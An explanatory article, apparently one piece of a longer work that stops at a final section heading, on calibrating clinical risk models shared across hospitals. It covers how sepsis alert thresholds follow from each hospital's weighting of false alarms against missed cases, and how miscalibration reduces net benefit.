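# Calibration of a clinical risk model shared by hospitals that weigh errors differently

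## What a shared clinical risk model does and what calibration means

A clinical risk model is a learned function that uses a hospital's data on a patient, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, to estimate the probability of a particular event within a set time. The event may be death, readmission within 30 days, or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Clinicians use these probabilities to decide whom to examine, treat or watch more closely. Many hospitals get their model from a software company, so hundreds of them often share the same one. These hospitals treat different patients and disagree about how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more case.

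A risk model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the event happens. For example, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk have the event. Calibration would let all the hospitals use the same probabilities, because each could weigh them against its own view of the harms. Without calibration, a hospital has only a ranking of its patients and has to guess how far down the ranking to act.

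### From pooled records to an alert

In a 2025 survey of US hospitals, 70% reported using AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Among hospitals with any predictive AI, 74% had models from the company that supplies their electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. 68% had models from other companies, and 55% had models they had built themselves.

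The sepsis model from Epic Systems, the leading US vendor of such software, is an example of this route. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model's second version reached Mass General Brigham, a health system of nine hospitals. Epic developed the model on records from three other health systems and fixed its inputs and form. The model is a large set of decision trees whose outputs add up to a score. Staff at Mass General Brigham then matched each input to the corresponding field in their own records and retrained the model on about 250,000 local encounters. The retrained model scored every adult in the hospital from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. During the study, the scores went into the record system but clinicians did not see them. If a health system turns on the alerts, a score above a threshold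 it has chosen triggers a warning that prompts the clinician to consider treatment.

Local training of this kind is optional, and hospitals can still share the resulting model. The nine hospitals used one locally trained function, although sepsis occurred in 3.9% of encounters at the academic centres, 2.3% at the community hospitals and 0.9% at the critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural.

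Hospitals share models because a single site may have too few cases to train its own. Those last two hospitals together saw 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, far too few to train a model with dozens of inputs. Even checking a finished model is hard for a small site. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, judge that 5,000 separate validation studies of a sepsis model would take too much time and money. A vendor can pool records from large systems and install the resulting model wherever its software already runs. Epic counted 731 hospitals on version 2 in August 2025, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

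### Counting errors in 1,000 patients

Counting a model's errors requires a fixed definition of the event, and definitions differ. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters and found rates of 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2%, so no single set of predicted risks can be calibrated for all three.

The table below scales down results from Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, without local training, on 31,951 hospital stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. They counted a score of 25 or more as an alert, using the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

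| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 (true positives) | 120 (false positives) | 140 |
| No alert | 13 (false negatives) | 847 (true negatives) | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

A false positive is an alert for a patient who does not have the event, and a false negative is a patient who has the event but gets no alert. Prevalence is the share of patients who have the event, here 3.3%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event who get an alert, here 20 of 33, or about 61% (the published figure, before rounding to whole patients, is 62%). Specificity is the share of patients without the event who get no alert, here 847 of 967, or 88%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 20 of 140, or about 14%. Clinicians who answer these alerts find six false alarms for each real case, despite the high specificity, because patients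 without sepsis outnumber those with it by 29 to 1.

These figures count each hospital stay once. A model that issues a new score every 15 minutes has many more chances to be wrong. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed scores hour by hour, comparing each with what happened over the next eight hours, the positive predictive value fell to about 4%.

Unlike all the measures so far except prevalence, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 1,000 patients form 33 × 967 = 31,911 such pairs, and the AUROC of 0.86 that Tuttle and colleagues found means that the model ranked about 27,400 of them correctly. This ability to rank patients is called discrimination.

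### Reading a calibration plot

Let Y be 1 if the patient has the event and 0 if not, and let p be the predicted risk. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* defines a model as calibrated if Pr[Y = 1 | p = r] = r for every value r. A calibration plot shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share of patients who had the event on the vertical axis. The analyst sorts patients by predicted risk, usually into ten equal groups, and plots one point per group, or fits a smooth curve through the individual outcomes. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. If a group with an average predicted risk of 30% has an event rate of 12%, its point falls below the diagonal, and the model overestimates risk there. Points above the diagonal mean that the model underestimates risk. If the curve is above the diagonal at low risks and below it at high risks,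 the model's predictions are too extreme at both ends.

Raw scores often fail this test, and a scale from 0 to 100 makes them easy to misread as percentages. At Mass General Brigham, a sepsis score of 60 did not correspond to a 60% risk. Dutta and colleagues summarised the gap with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the absolute difference between average predicted risk and event rate in each group, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. The ECE was 0.05, or 5 percentage points, under the definition of sepsis that the hospitals had used to train the model. The average gap was therefore larger than the event rate, which was 2.9%. The ECE also changes with the choice of groups, and it doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

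Two other numbers do give the direction. They come from a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of p

The calibration slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1, and its ideal value is 0. A positive intercept means that the model underestimates risk on average, and a negative intercept means that it overestimates risk. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, it had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93. That intercept multiplies the predicted odds by e^0.81, about 2.25, so a woman with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk closer to 20%.

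The slope measures the spread of the predicted risks. A slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low predictions too low, the usual sign of overfitting, in which a model has learned the noise in its training data. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that was developed at 18 European and American centres and then tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its slope there was 0.63. If the slope were the only problem, patients given a risk of 90% would have an actual risk of 80%, and patients given 10% would have an actual risk of 20%. But the intercept was −1.04, which means the model also greatly overestimated risk on average.

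### Four levels of calibration

"Calibrated" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) distinguished four levels of calibration, each of which implies the ones below it.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the event rate. A model that assigned every patient the event rate as their predicted risk would meet this condition. Weak calibration requires an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A logistic regression fitted in the standard way always meets this condition on its own training data, so the check is informative only on new patients. It can also miss substantial miscalibration. In one simulation, a model that omitted a transformation one predictor needed had a perfect intercept and slope, but its smoothed curve deviated from the diagonal.

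Moderate calibration, the ordinary definition given by the equation above, means that among patients with the same predicted risk, the event rate equals that risk. Strong calibration requires the event rate to equal the predicted risk for every combination of predictor values, not just on average among patients with the same predicted risk.

The researchers simulated the difference between moderate and strong calibration with four predictors of three values each, which makes 81 combinations. A model with two coefficients too large and two too small had perfect moderate calibration, yet the event rates for individual combinations scattered around the diagonal. Strong calibration is also nearly impossible to verify. With 100 patients, many combinations contained a single person, so their event rate could only be 0 or 1. With 10,000 patients for development and another 10,000 for validation,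 the combinations still missed the diagonal. They reached it only with 10 million patients for each. Real models use continuous measurements, so there may be as many combinations as patients. They would also need the correct mathematical form, every interaction between predictors, and inputs that all hospitals measure in the same way. The researchers therefore call strong calibration a utopia and recommend moderate calibration as the goal. They support this by proving that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model are, on average, no worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

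Checking moderate calibration with a smoothed curve takes a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it, which means about 6,000 hospital stays at a prevalence of 3.3%. A model that is calibrated across many hospitals can still be miscalibrated at one of them. Suppose that half of the patients given a 50% risk belong to a type whose actual risk is 40%, and half to a type whose actual risk is 60%. The model is calibrated for this mixture, but at a hospital that sees almost only the first type, it overestimates their risk by about ten percentage points. Moderate calibration therefore depends on the population as well as the model, so a vendor cannot establish it once for all its customers.

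### Good ranking with wrong risks

A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. If we divide every risk that a calibrated model predicts by 20, patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change, but the predicted risks are now 20 times too low. In an example from Swaminathan and colleagues, a patient with a 40% risk of a heart attack would hear that it was 2% and go without preventive treatment that would have helped. No predicted risk would exceed 5%, so a site that acts at 10% would never act, and its sensitivity would be zero.

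Conversely, a model that gave each of the 1,000 patients in the table a risk of 3.3% would have moderate calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, so it would not help in choosing whom to examine.

Less extreme cases occur in practice. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 and QRISK2-2011 had one of 0.771, so anyone choosing by discrimination would have seen a tie or picked NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

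### The problem in symbols

Let x stand for everything the model takes from a patient's record, and let p(x) be the single function that all sites share. The sites are k = 1, …, K. Each has its own patient distribution D_k, which fixes both the kinds of patient who arrive and the actual risk q_k(x) of a patient with record x. The model is calibrated at site k if

Pr_k[Y = 1 | p(x) = r] = r for every r,

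where Pr_k is probability under D_k. That is K separate conditions on one function, and they can conflict. If patients with identical records have an actual risk of 10% at one hospital and 30% at another, a model trained on both in equal numbers will learn 20%, which is right for the pool and wrong at each hospital. Such variation is common: *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) notes that performance often differs between centres, most notably in calibration, and warns against generalising from a single one.

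Each site also has its own pair of costs. C_FP is the net harm of acting on a patient without the condition, and C_FN the net harm of not acting on a patient with it. Site k acts when p(x) reaches a threshold t_k, which its two costs determine, and its average cost per patient is

C_FP × Pr_k[p(x) ≥ t_k and Y = 0] + C_FN × Pr_k[p(x) < t_k and Y = 1].

For the 1,000 patients in the table, this comes to 0.120 × C_FP + 0.013 × C_FN, compared with 0.033 × C_FN for a site that never alerted. The alerts are therefore worthwhile only where one missed case is worse than six false alarms, and two hospitals with the same patients and the same model could reasonably disagree about whether it is.

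A perfect model would give every site the true probability p*(x) = Pr[Y = 1 | x], where x includes whatever makes one hospital's patients differ from another's. Each site could then minimise its own expected loss by applying its own simple rule to that number, as *Omnipredictors* (2021) explains for general loss functions. According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025), in most settings no one can learn p* from the available data and computing power, so sites have to use an estimate p(x) whose error varies with x.

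## How a hospital's costs set its alert threshold

A hospital that has a calibrated risk for a patient still has to decide whether that risk is high enough to act on. Let q be the patient's actual risk. If clinicians act, there is a 1 − q chance that the patient does not have the condition, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − q) × C_FP. If they do nothing, the expected cost is q × C_FN. Acting costs less when

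q × C_FN > (1 − q) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold t. When the model is calibrated, the hospital can use the predicted risk p in place of q. If the hospital considers one missed case as bad as R false alarms, then t = 1 / (1 + R), whatever unit it uses for harm.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) introduced this reasoning to medicine and derived two thresholds for the same patient. A physician should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the higher one, and test first in between. Each action therefore has its own threshold, so an alert that prompts a nurse to look at a patient can fire at a lower risk than one that starts antibiotics.

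Two hypothetical hospitals use the same calibrated model. Hospital A thinks a missed case is as bad as 19 false alarms, so its threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Hospital B thinks it is as bad as 4 false alarms, so its threshold is 1/5, or 20%. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of 12%, and 12 of them have the condition. Acting on all 100 produces 88 false alarms at either hospital. Ignoring them misses 12 cases, which Hospital A counts as 12 × 19 = 228 false alarms and Hospital B as 12 × 4 = 48. Hospital A should therefore act and Hospital B should not, though both can use the 12% prediction without adjusting it.

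C_FP and C_FN are net harms, so a hospital has to subtract the harm that remains when clinicians make the right decision. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues show this with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (2019). They score each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe complications: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected one, 5 for unnecessary surgery and 0 for a healthy woman left alone. The net harm is 95 − 15 = 80 for a missed cancer and 5 − 0 = 5 for unnecessary surgery, so the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), about 6%. If treatment were much less effective and a detected cancer scored 75, the net harm of a miss would fall to 20 and the threshold would rise to 20%.

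### Why hospitals weigh the errors differently

The harm from a false alarm depends on staffing. Responding to one takes a few minutes, and on a ward without spare nurses those minutes come from another sick patient's care. Wynants and colleagues make the same point about health systems with long waiting lists, where false positives delay treatment for people who need it.

Distance can raise or lower the threshold. If a small hospital has no intensive care unit and the nearest one is two hours away, late recognition of sepsis does more harm there, which raises C_FN. But if the hospital usually responds to an alert by transferring the patient, false alarms take up ambulances and distant beds, so C_FP rises as well.

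The harm done by treatment also varies. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) derive the threshold for a model that predicts the event treatment is meant to prevent, such as a repeat blood clot. Treatment lowers a patient's risk M by a fixed fraction, the relative risk reduction (RRR), and exposes everyone who takes it to the same harm H. Treatment is worthwhile when M × RRR > H, so the threshold is H / RRR. Suppose a blood thinner prevents 80% of repeat clots and causes a serious bleed in 4% of patients. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold is 5%. A hospital that monitored the drug closely enough to halve the bleeds would have a threshold of 2.5%. The general formula gives the same thresholds when C_FP is H and C_FN is RRR − H, the net harm of withholding the drug from someone who would have had a clot.

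Financial penalties affect the hospital more than the patient. Medicare, the US federal insurer for older people, pays less to hospitals with high readmission rates, which gives them a reason to lower their threshold for follow-up care. Wynants and colleagues recommend counting costs from society's perspective rather than the provider's. From that perspective, the penalty only moves money between two institutions, so it should not affect the threshold.

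Patients also weigh errors differently. In the blood-thinner example, someone who thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a clot has a threshold of 10% rather than 5%. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) suggests that men considering a prostate biopsy might have thresholds anywhere from 10% to 40%. A doctor can ask a patient about his preferences before a biopsy, but a sepsis alert goes to a nurse without anyone asking the patient, so the hospital has to choose one threshold for people with different preferences.

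### Net benefit and decision curves

Knowing its threshold does not tell a hospital whether the model is worth using. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a measure called net benefit to answer this:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of patients. The factor t / (1 − t) is the exchange rate between the two errors, 1/19 for Hospital A and 1/4 for Hospital B. A net benefit of 0.020 is worth as much as finding 20 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms.

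Suppose 1,000 patients fall into three groups and the model is calibrated in each. It assigns a risk of 0.5% to 800 patients, 10% to 140 and 25% to 60, so the groups contain 4, 14 and 15 cases. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 patients at each hospital's exchange rate.

| Alert rule | True positives | False positives | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 5% or more | 29 | 171 | 20.0 | −13.8 |
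| Risk of 20% or more | 15 | 45 | 12.6 | 3.8 |
| Everyone | 33 | 967 | −17.9 | −208.8 |
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each hospital does best with its own alert threshold, and Hospital B would do better with no model than with Hospital A's threshold. Hospital A accepts up to 19 false alarms per case, but its alerts contain only about six per case because the threshold applies to the least risky patient who triggers an alert, and most of the others have a higher risk.

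Among the 1,000 Boston patients from the previous section, the 20 true and 120 false positives give a net benefit of 13.7 per 1,000 at Hospital A's exchange rate and −10 at Hospital B's. Net benefit also depends on prevalence, and *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives a formula in terms of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, so a site can put in its own event rate. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a sepsis rate of 0.9%, as at Mass General Brigham's critical access hospitals, net benefit is −0.9 per 1,000 even at Hospital A's exchange rate.

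A decision curve plots net benefit against t over a range of thresholds. At each threshold, the analyst counts the true and false positives among patients with p ≥ t and computes the net benefit. Two reference lines show the net benefit of acting on everyone and on no one. The line for acting on everyone crosses zero where t equals the prevalence. Vickers and colleagues gave an example with 740 men referred for prostate biopsy, 192 of whom had cancer. Their model had a higher net benefit than biopsying every man from a threshold of about 10%, and a higher one than biopsying none up to about 90%. Any man with a threshold between 10% and 40% would therefore do at least as well with the model, so the analysts did not need to know his exact threshold.

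The review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* found that decision curves are still uncommon in research on machine learning for cardiac surgery.

### When staff can answer only so many alerts

The formula applies only if a hospital can act on every patient above its threshold. Suppose Hospital A has only enough nurses to answer 60 alerts per 1,000 patients. It should then alert on the 60 patients at highest risk, which is Hospital B's rule, and its net benefit falls from 20.0 to 12.6. Its cutoff is now a rank instead of a fixed risk, and the risk at that rank will change from day to day with the patients on the ward. Calibration still helps, because the hospital can use the predicted risks to estimate what more staff would achieve. The next patient in line has a 10% risk. For Hospital A, checking that patient adds an expected 0.9 false alarms and prevents expected harm equivalent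 to 1.9 false alarms. For Hospital B, the harm prevented is equivalent to only 0.4 false alarms, so an extra nurse would not be worthwhile.

Some programmes select patients by rank from the start. In a readmission simulation in *Beyond predictive metrics*, a provider picks the two highest-risk patients each day from those not already chosen. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) tests a method that picks a threshold under a fixed budget, using different weights for efficiency and fairness. The budget, rather than the preferred trade-off between the two, determined the threshold in 7,275 of 9,000 cases. That share depends on how tight the tested budgets were, so it is not an estimate of how often hospitals hit their limits.

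Staff also see patients whom the model did not flag. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, simulated a sepsis workflow that NewYork-Presbyterian was considering, using records of 85,160 encounters at eight hospitals. One physician assistant covers 200 patients per shift and can check only a limited number. The researchers assumed that an unflagged patient has a 10% chance of needing a check, because another clinician requests one, and that a flag raises the chance to 60%. The physician assistant handles requests in the order they arrive.

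The best cutoff then depends on the number of checks available. With 40 checks, the assistant should receive flags for the top 40 patients, because the 10% base rate produces 20 requests and the flags add another 20. With 60 checks, it should receive flags for the top 80. With fewer than 28 checks, flags from Epic's model should stop at the top 16 patients, because further flags would take checks from sicker patients. Always flagging the top 20% or top 40% of patients reached up to 40% fewer sepsis cases in time than the best cutoff.

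The 40% is a rough estimate rather than a measured loss, because the simulation relied on a clinical collaborator's estimates of how staff behave and assumed that every check leads to timely treatment. A tight limit on checks can also change which model is best. In the simulation, with 10 to 30 checks per shift, a model with an AUROC of 0.806 reached 13% more cases on average than Epic's model, whose AUROC was 0.826, because it ranked patients better near the top of the list.

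Hospitals can sometimes relax their capacity limits. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) define realised net benefit as the net benefit a hospital can achieve under its constraints. They consider an intensive care unit with three free beds, where the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. Converting beds recovers some of the benefit lost to the bed limit, but a false positive is worse in a converted bed, so the hospital needs a higher threshold for the fourth patient than for the first three.

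### Alert fatigue

The formula also assumes that every false alarm has the same cost, however many came before it. In practice, clinicians who see too many false alarms stop responding. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) cites research in which clinicians overrode between roughly half and 96% of medication safety alerts. An extra false alarm therefore takes time to check and also makes clinicians less likely to respond to the next real one.

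The best threshold can change if clinicians answer a smaller share of alerts when there are more of them. Suppose that Hospital A's clinicians answer 90% of alerts when there are 60 per 1,000 patients but only half when there are 200, and that ignored alerts have no effect. At the 5% threshold, which produces 200 alerts, they act on 14.5 of the 29 cases and 85.5 false alarms, for a net benefit of 10.0 per 1,000 patients. At the 20% threshold, which produces 60 alerts, they act on 13.5 of the 15 cases and 40.5 false alarms, for a net benefit of 11.4. Hospital A now does better with the 20% threshold, although its view of the harms has not changed. When the response rate depends on the total number of alerts, no formula for a single patient gives the right threshold, and the hospital has to compare whole alert policies.

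Many hospitals let clinicians mute alerts to reduce the alert burden, but muting can hide real cases. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert from Epic's model, the hour-by-hour AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, mute the alerts that would have come closer to its onset. Hospitals can also merge repeated alerts. In Boulanger's system, which scores patients every five minutes, treating a run of alerts as one episode cut the alert burden from 21.2 to 2.11 per patient per day at a sensitivity of 90%. A hospital therefore has to decide whether its cost ratio applies to a score, an episode or a whole stay.

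### How hospitals choose thresholds in practice

Hospitals often start with a threshold suggested by the vendor, such as Epic's score of 25. Tuttle and colleagues note that health systems then set their own thresholds after local validation. If a score of 25 meant a 25% probability of sepsis, using it as the threshold would imply that a missed case is only three times as bad as a false alarm.

Other methods start from a performance target or a statistical criterion. A hospital may decide to catch 90% of cases and accept however many alerts that takes. Or it may maximise F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value:

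F1 = 2 × true positives / (alerts + patients with the event).

Alerting on one more patient with risk p adds, on average, 2p to the top of the F1 fraction and 1 to the bottom. F1 therefore rises only if p is more than half the current F1, so for a calibrated score the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. That threshold depends on how well the model ranks patients and how common the event is, but not on how much either error harms patients.

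MedROAD V3, the system Boulanger describes, shows how much the results of these methods can differ. It predicts whether patients in cardiac intensive care will deteriorate within 12 hours. Boulanger tested it on 5,049 held-out patients and found an AUROC of 0.816. Its expected calibration error was 0.001, so its scores can be read as probabilities. The last column below gives (1 − t) / t, the threshold formula in reverse.

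| Cut | How it was set | False alarms as bad as one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.023 | 90% sensitivity | 42 |
| 0.153 | Maximum F1 | 5.5 |
| 0.167 | Assumed cost ratio of 5 | 5 |
| 0.72 | Constant in the software's settings | 0.4 |

At a threshold of 0.72, F1 was 0.078. In an earlier test at the same threshold, only 621 of 160,748 five-minute windows triggered an alert, and the system caught 13% of the stays in which a patient deteriorated. The ranking and calibration were both sound, so a hospital that checked only those would have found nothing wrong. Boulanger warns that staff are least likely to notice a failure when the system rarely alerts.

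No one had ever fitted the 0.72 threshold to any group of patients, although the software's documentation described it as the threshold that maximised F1. On a calibrated score, that threshold is half the maximum F1, so it cannot exceed 0.5. The example shows the danger of inheriting an unexplained constant, but not that a threshold chosen well at one hospital fails at another.

Wynants and colleagues explain that the threshold for a perfectly calibrated model depends on the costs alone, and that prevalence matters only when calibration is imperfect. Two hospitals with the same cost ratio can therefore share a threshold if the model is calibrated at both, although they will still get different numbers of alerts. Boulanger concludes that every site must derive its own threshold from local data, because the right one depends on the local event rate, the spread of scores and the cost ratio.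 That is true of the threshold that maximizes F1, but it goes too far for one based on costs.

Other statistical rules also imply judgments about how bad each error is. Minimising misclassifications treats the two errors as equally bad, which means a threshold of 50% for a calibrated model. Maximising Youden's index, which is based on the sum of sensitivity and specificity, puts a calibrated model's threshold at the prevalence. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* reports results at a Youden threshold alongside thresholds from 5% to 30%. Applied to sepsis at Mass General Brigham, Youden's rule would make a missed case as bad as about 25 false alarms at the academic centres, where the sepsis rate was 3.9%, and about 110 at the critical access hospitals, where it was 0.9%. The rule would imply this fourfold difference even if nobody at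 the hospitals believed in it. Thresholds chosen because they are easy to remember have a similar problem, and *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* describes the excess risk to patients who fall between the round number and the better threshold.

### Hospitals seldom state their costs

One objection is that hospitals almost never write down a cost ratio. Boulanger knows of no empirical estimate for deterioration alerts in cardiac intensive care, and calls the ratio of 5 illustrative. Wynants and colleagues write that reliable cost data are rarely available and may not apply in other places or periods.

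Any alert threshold on a calibrated risk implies a judgment about how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, even if the hospital has never stated one. A hospital that alerts at 10% is acting as if one missed case were as bad as nine false alarms. Staff can look at that ratio and decide whether they agree with it. Few clinicians would defend the ratio implied by MedROAD's threshold of 0.72, which treats a false alarm as about two and a half times as bad as a missed deterioration.

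Hospitals can also estimate a ratio without a formal study. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* recommends asking about common medical practice, such as how many patients clinicians would be willing to test to find one case. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for the highest and lowest sensible answers and checking the model over that range. If the model has a higher net benefit across the range than acting on everyone or on no one, the hospital can adopt it before settling the exact ratio, though it still has to choose an alert threshold.

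A hospital's alert threshold is weaker evidence of how it weighs errors when other things determined the threshold. If Hospital A alerts at 20% because it has only enough nurses for 60 alerts, the implied ratio of 4 between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alert reflects its staffing, not its view of a missed case. The threshold also implies a ratio only when the score is calibrated. A hospital that alerts at a sepsis score of 25 can't tell what trade-off it has made until it finds out what proportion of its own patients with scores near 25 develop sepsis.

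## What miscalibration costs at different thresholds

A wrong probability does harm only when it changes what clinicians do. Suppose a model gives a group of patients the predicted risk p, and their actual risk is q. Because C_FP equals t × (C_FP + C_FN), the previous section's expected costs of acting and of doing nothing differ by

(1 − q) × C_FP − q × C_FN = (t − q) × (C_FP + C_FN).

If p and q lie on the same side of t, the hospital makes the choice it would have made with the true risk, and it loses nothing. If they lie on opposite sides, it makes the wrong choice, and the excess cost per patient is

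|q − t| × (C_FP + C_FN).

The predicted risk determines whether the hospital pays this cost, but not how large the cost is.

Hospitals A and B from the previous section can use the same model but be harmed by different errors. If the harm of a false alarm is 1, the harms of a false alarm and a missed case add up to 20 at Hospital A, which has a threshold of 5%, and to 5 at Hospital B, which has a threshold of 20%.

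| Predicted risk | Actual risk | Excess cost at Hospital A | Excess cost at Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0 (acts, correctly) | 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 (wrongly does nothing) |
| 10% | 3% | 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 (wrongly acts) | 0 (does nothing, correctly) |

The previous section's example had 140 patients per 1,000 with a predicted risk of 10%. If their actual risk is 3%, Hospital A's net benefit falls from 20.0 to 9.7 per 1,000, and the hospital would do better to ignore these patients. If their actual risk is 25%, Hospital B's net benefit stays at 3.8, although accurate predictions would have raised it to 12.5. Hospital B's alerts are as accurate as before, so a review of the alerts alone would not reveal the loss.

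The size of a calibration error is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. Hospital B loses nothing if patients with a predicted risk of 21% have an actual risk of 90%, but it loses the equivalent of 0.20 false alarms per patient if the predicted risk is 19% and the actual risk is 24%. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which half of the predictions are 40% and half are 60%, while the actual rates are 20% and 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2, yet a user with a threshold of 50% loses nothing. A user with a threshold of 30% would lose the equivalent of a third of a false alarm on each case predicted at 40%.

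### When a model is worse than no model

A hospital can do worse by using a miscalibrated model than by ignoring it. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, call a model clinically harmful if its net benefit is lower than that of acting on everyone or of acting on no one. They simulated 500,000 patients at a time, using a model with one predictor. They started from exact risks and distorted the intercept or the slope, which left the patients' ranking and the AUROC unchanged. Every distortion reduced net benefit, but only some made the model harmful.

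| Distortion | Thresholds below the event rate | Thresholds above the event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Risks too high | Not harmful | Can be worse than acting on no one |
| Risks too low | Can be worse than acting on everyone | Not harmful |
| Risks too extreme | Can be worse than acting on everyone | Can be worse than acting on no one |
| Risks too moderate | Not harmful | Not harmful |

The excess-cost formula explains the pattern. When predicted risks are too high, a hospital also acts on some patients whose actual risk is below its threshold. It still does at least as well as it would by acting on everyone, because the patients it leaves out are also below the threshold. At thresholds below the event rate, acting on everyone is the better default, so the model cannot be harmful. At thresholds above the event rate, acting on no one is better, and the extra false alarms can make the model worse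 than that default. When predicted risks are too low, the argument reverses, and the model can be harmful only at thresholds below the event rate. Predicted risks that are too moderate are too high at the bottom of the scale and too low at the top, so they push the hospital towards whichever default is already better there.

Miscalibration can greatly reduce net benefit. One simulated setting had an event rate of 20%, an AUROC of 0.76 and predicted odds 2.7 times too high. A hospital with a threshold of 40% would act on everyone with an actual risk above about 20%. Its net benefit, calculated from the simulation's formulas, would be −29 per 1,000 patients, compared with 26 for correct risks. If the predicted odds were instead 2.7 times too low, a hospital with a threshold of 10% would act only above an actual risk of 23%. Its net benefit would be 103 per 1,000, compared with 126 for correct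 risks and 111 for acting on everyone.

Sepsis affects only a few percent of inpatients, so the thresholds of Hospitals A and B are both above the event rate. At either hospital, overestimating risk could make a sepsis model worse than no model. Underestimating risk would not, but it could still eliminate most of the benefit the hospital expected.

Van Calster and Vickers found that miscalibration did less damage when the model discriminated better and when the threshold was close to the event rate. When the slope is wrong, the calibration curve crosses the diagonal somewhere near the event rate, where the predicted risk is correct. With a slope of 0.25 and an event rate of 20%, the curve crossed at a predicted risk of 28%.

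The same problem appeared in real data. Researchers developed a model on 150 men in Norway who had received chemotherapy for testicular cancer, to predict whether the remaining lymph nodes contained only benign tissue. In 315 men in Indiana, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and the calibration slope was 0.53, so the predicted risks were too extreme. In Indiana, 27% of the men had only benign tissue, compared with 52% in Norway. The model was worse than classifying everyone as positive at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than classifying no one as positive at thresholds from 65% to 90%. Recalibration removed the harm, but this was partly guaranteed because the researchers recalibrated and tested the model on the same 315 men.

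Published validation studies have found miscalibrated models harmful at some thresholds. The NICE Framingham score overestimated cardiovascular risk in the United Kingdom, where 6.6% of women and 8.7% of men in the study population had an event, and was harmful at thresholds of about 20% and higher. Among men referred for prostate biopsy, 40.7% of whom had cancer, one risk calculator underestimated risk and was harmful at some thresholds below that rate, while another overestimated risk and was harmful at some thresholds above it.

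Miscalibration can also mislead a hospital choosing between two versions of a model. In the simulations, adding a marker raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.79, but the extended model could still have a lower net benefit than the calibrated original if it was miscalibrated. Conversely, if analysts fit the new model to local data and apply the old one unchanged, the old model's miscalibration makes the new marker look more useful than it is.

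### Measuring the loss at every threshold at once

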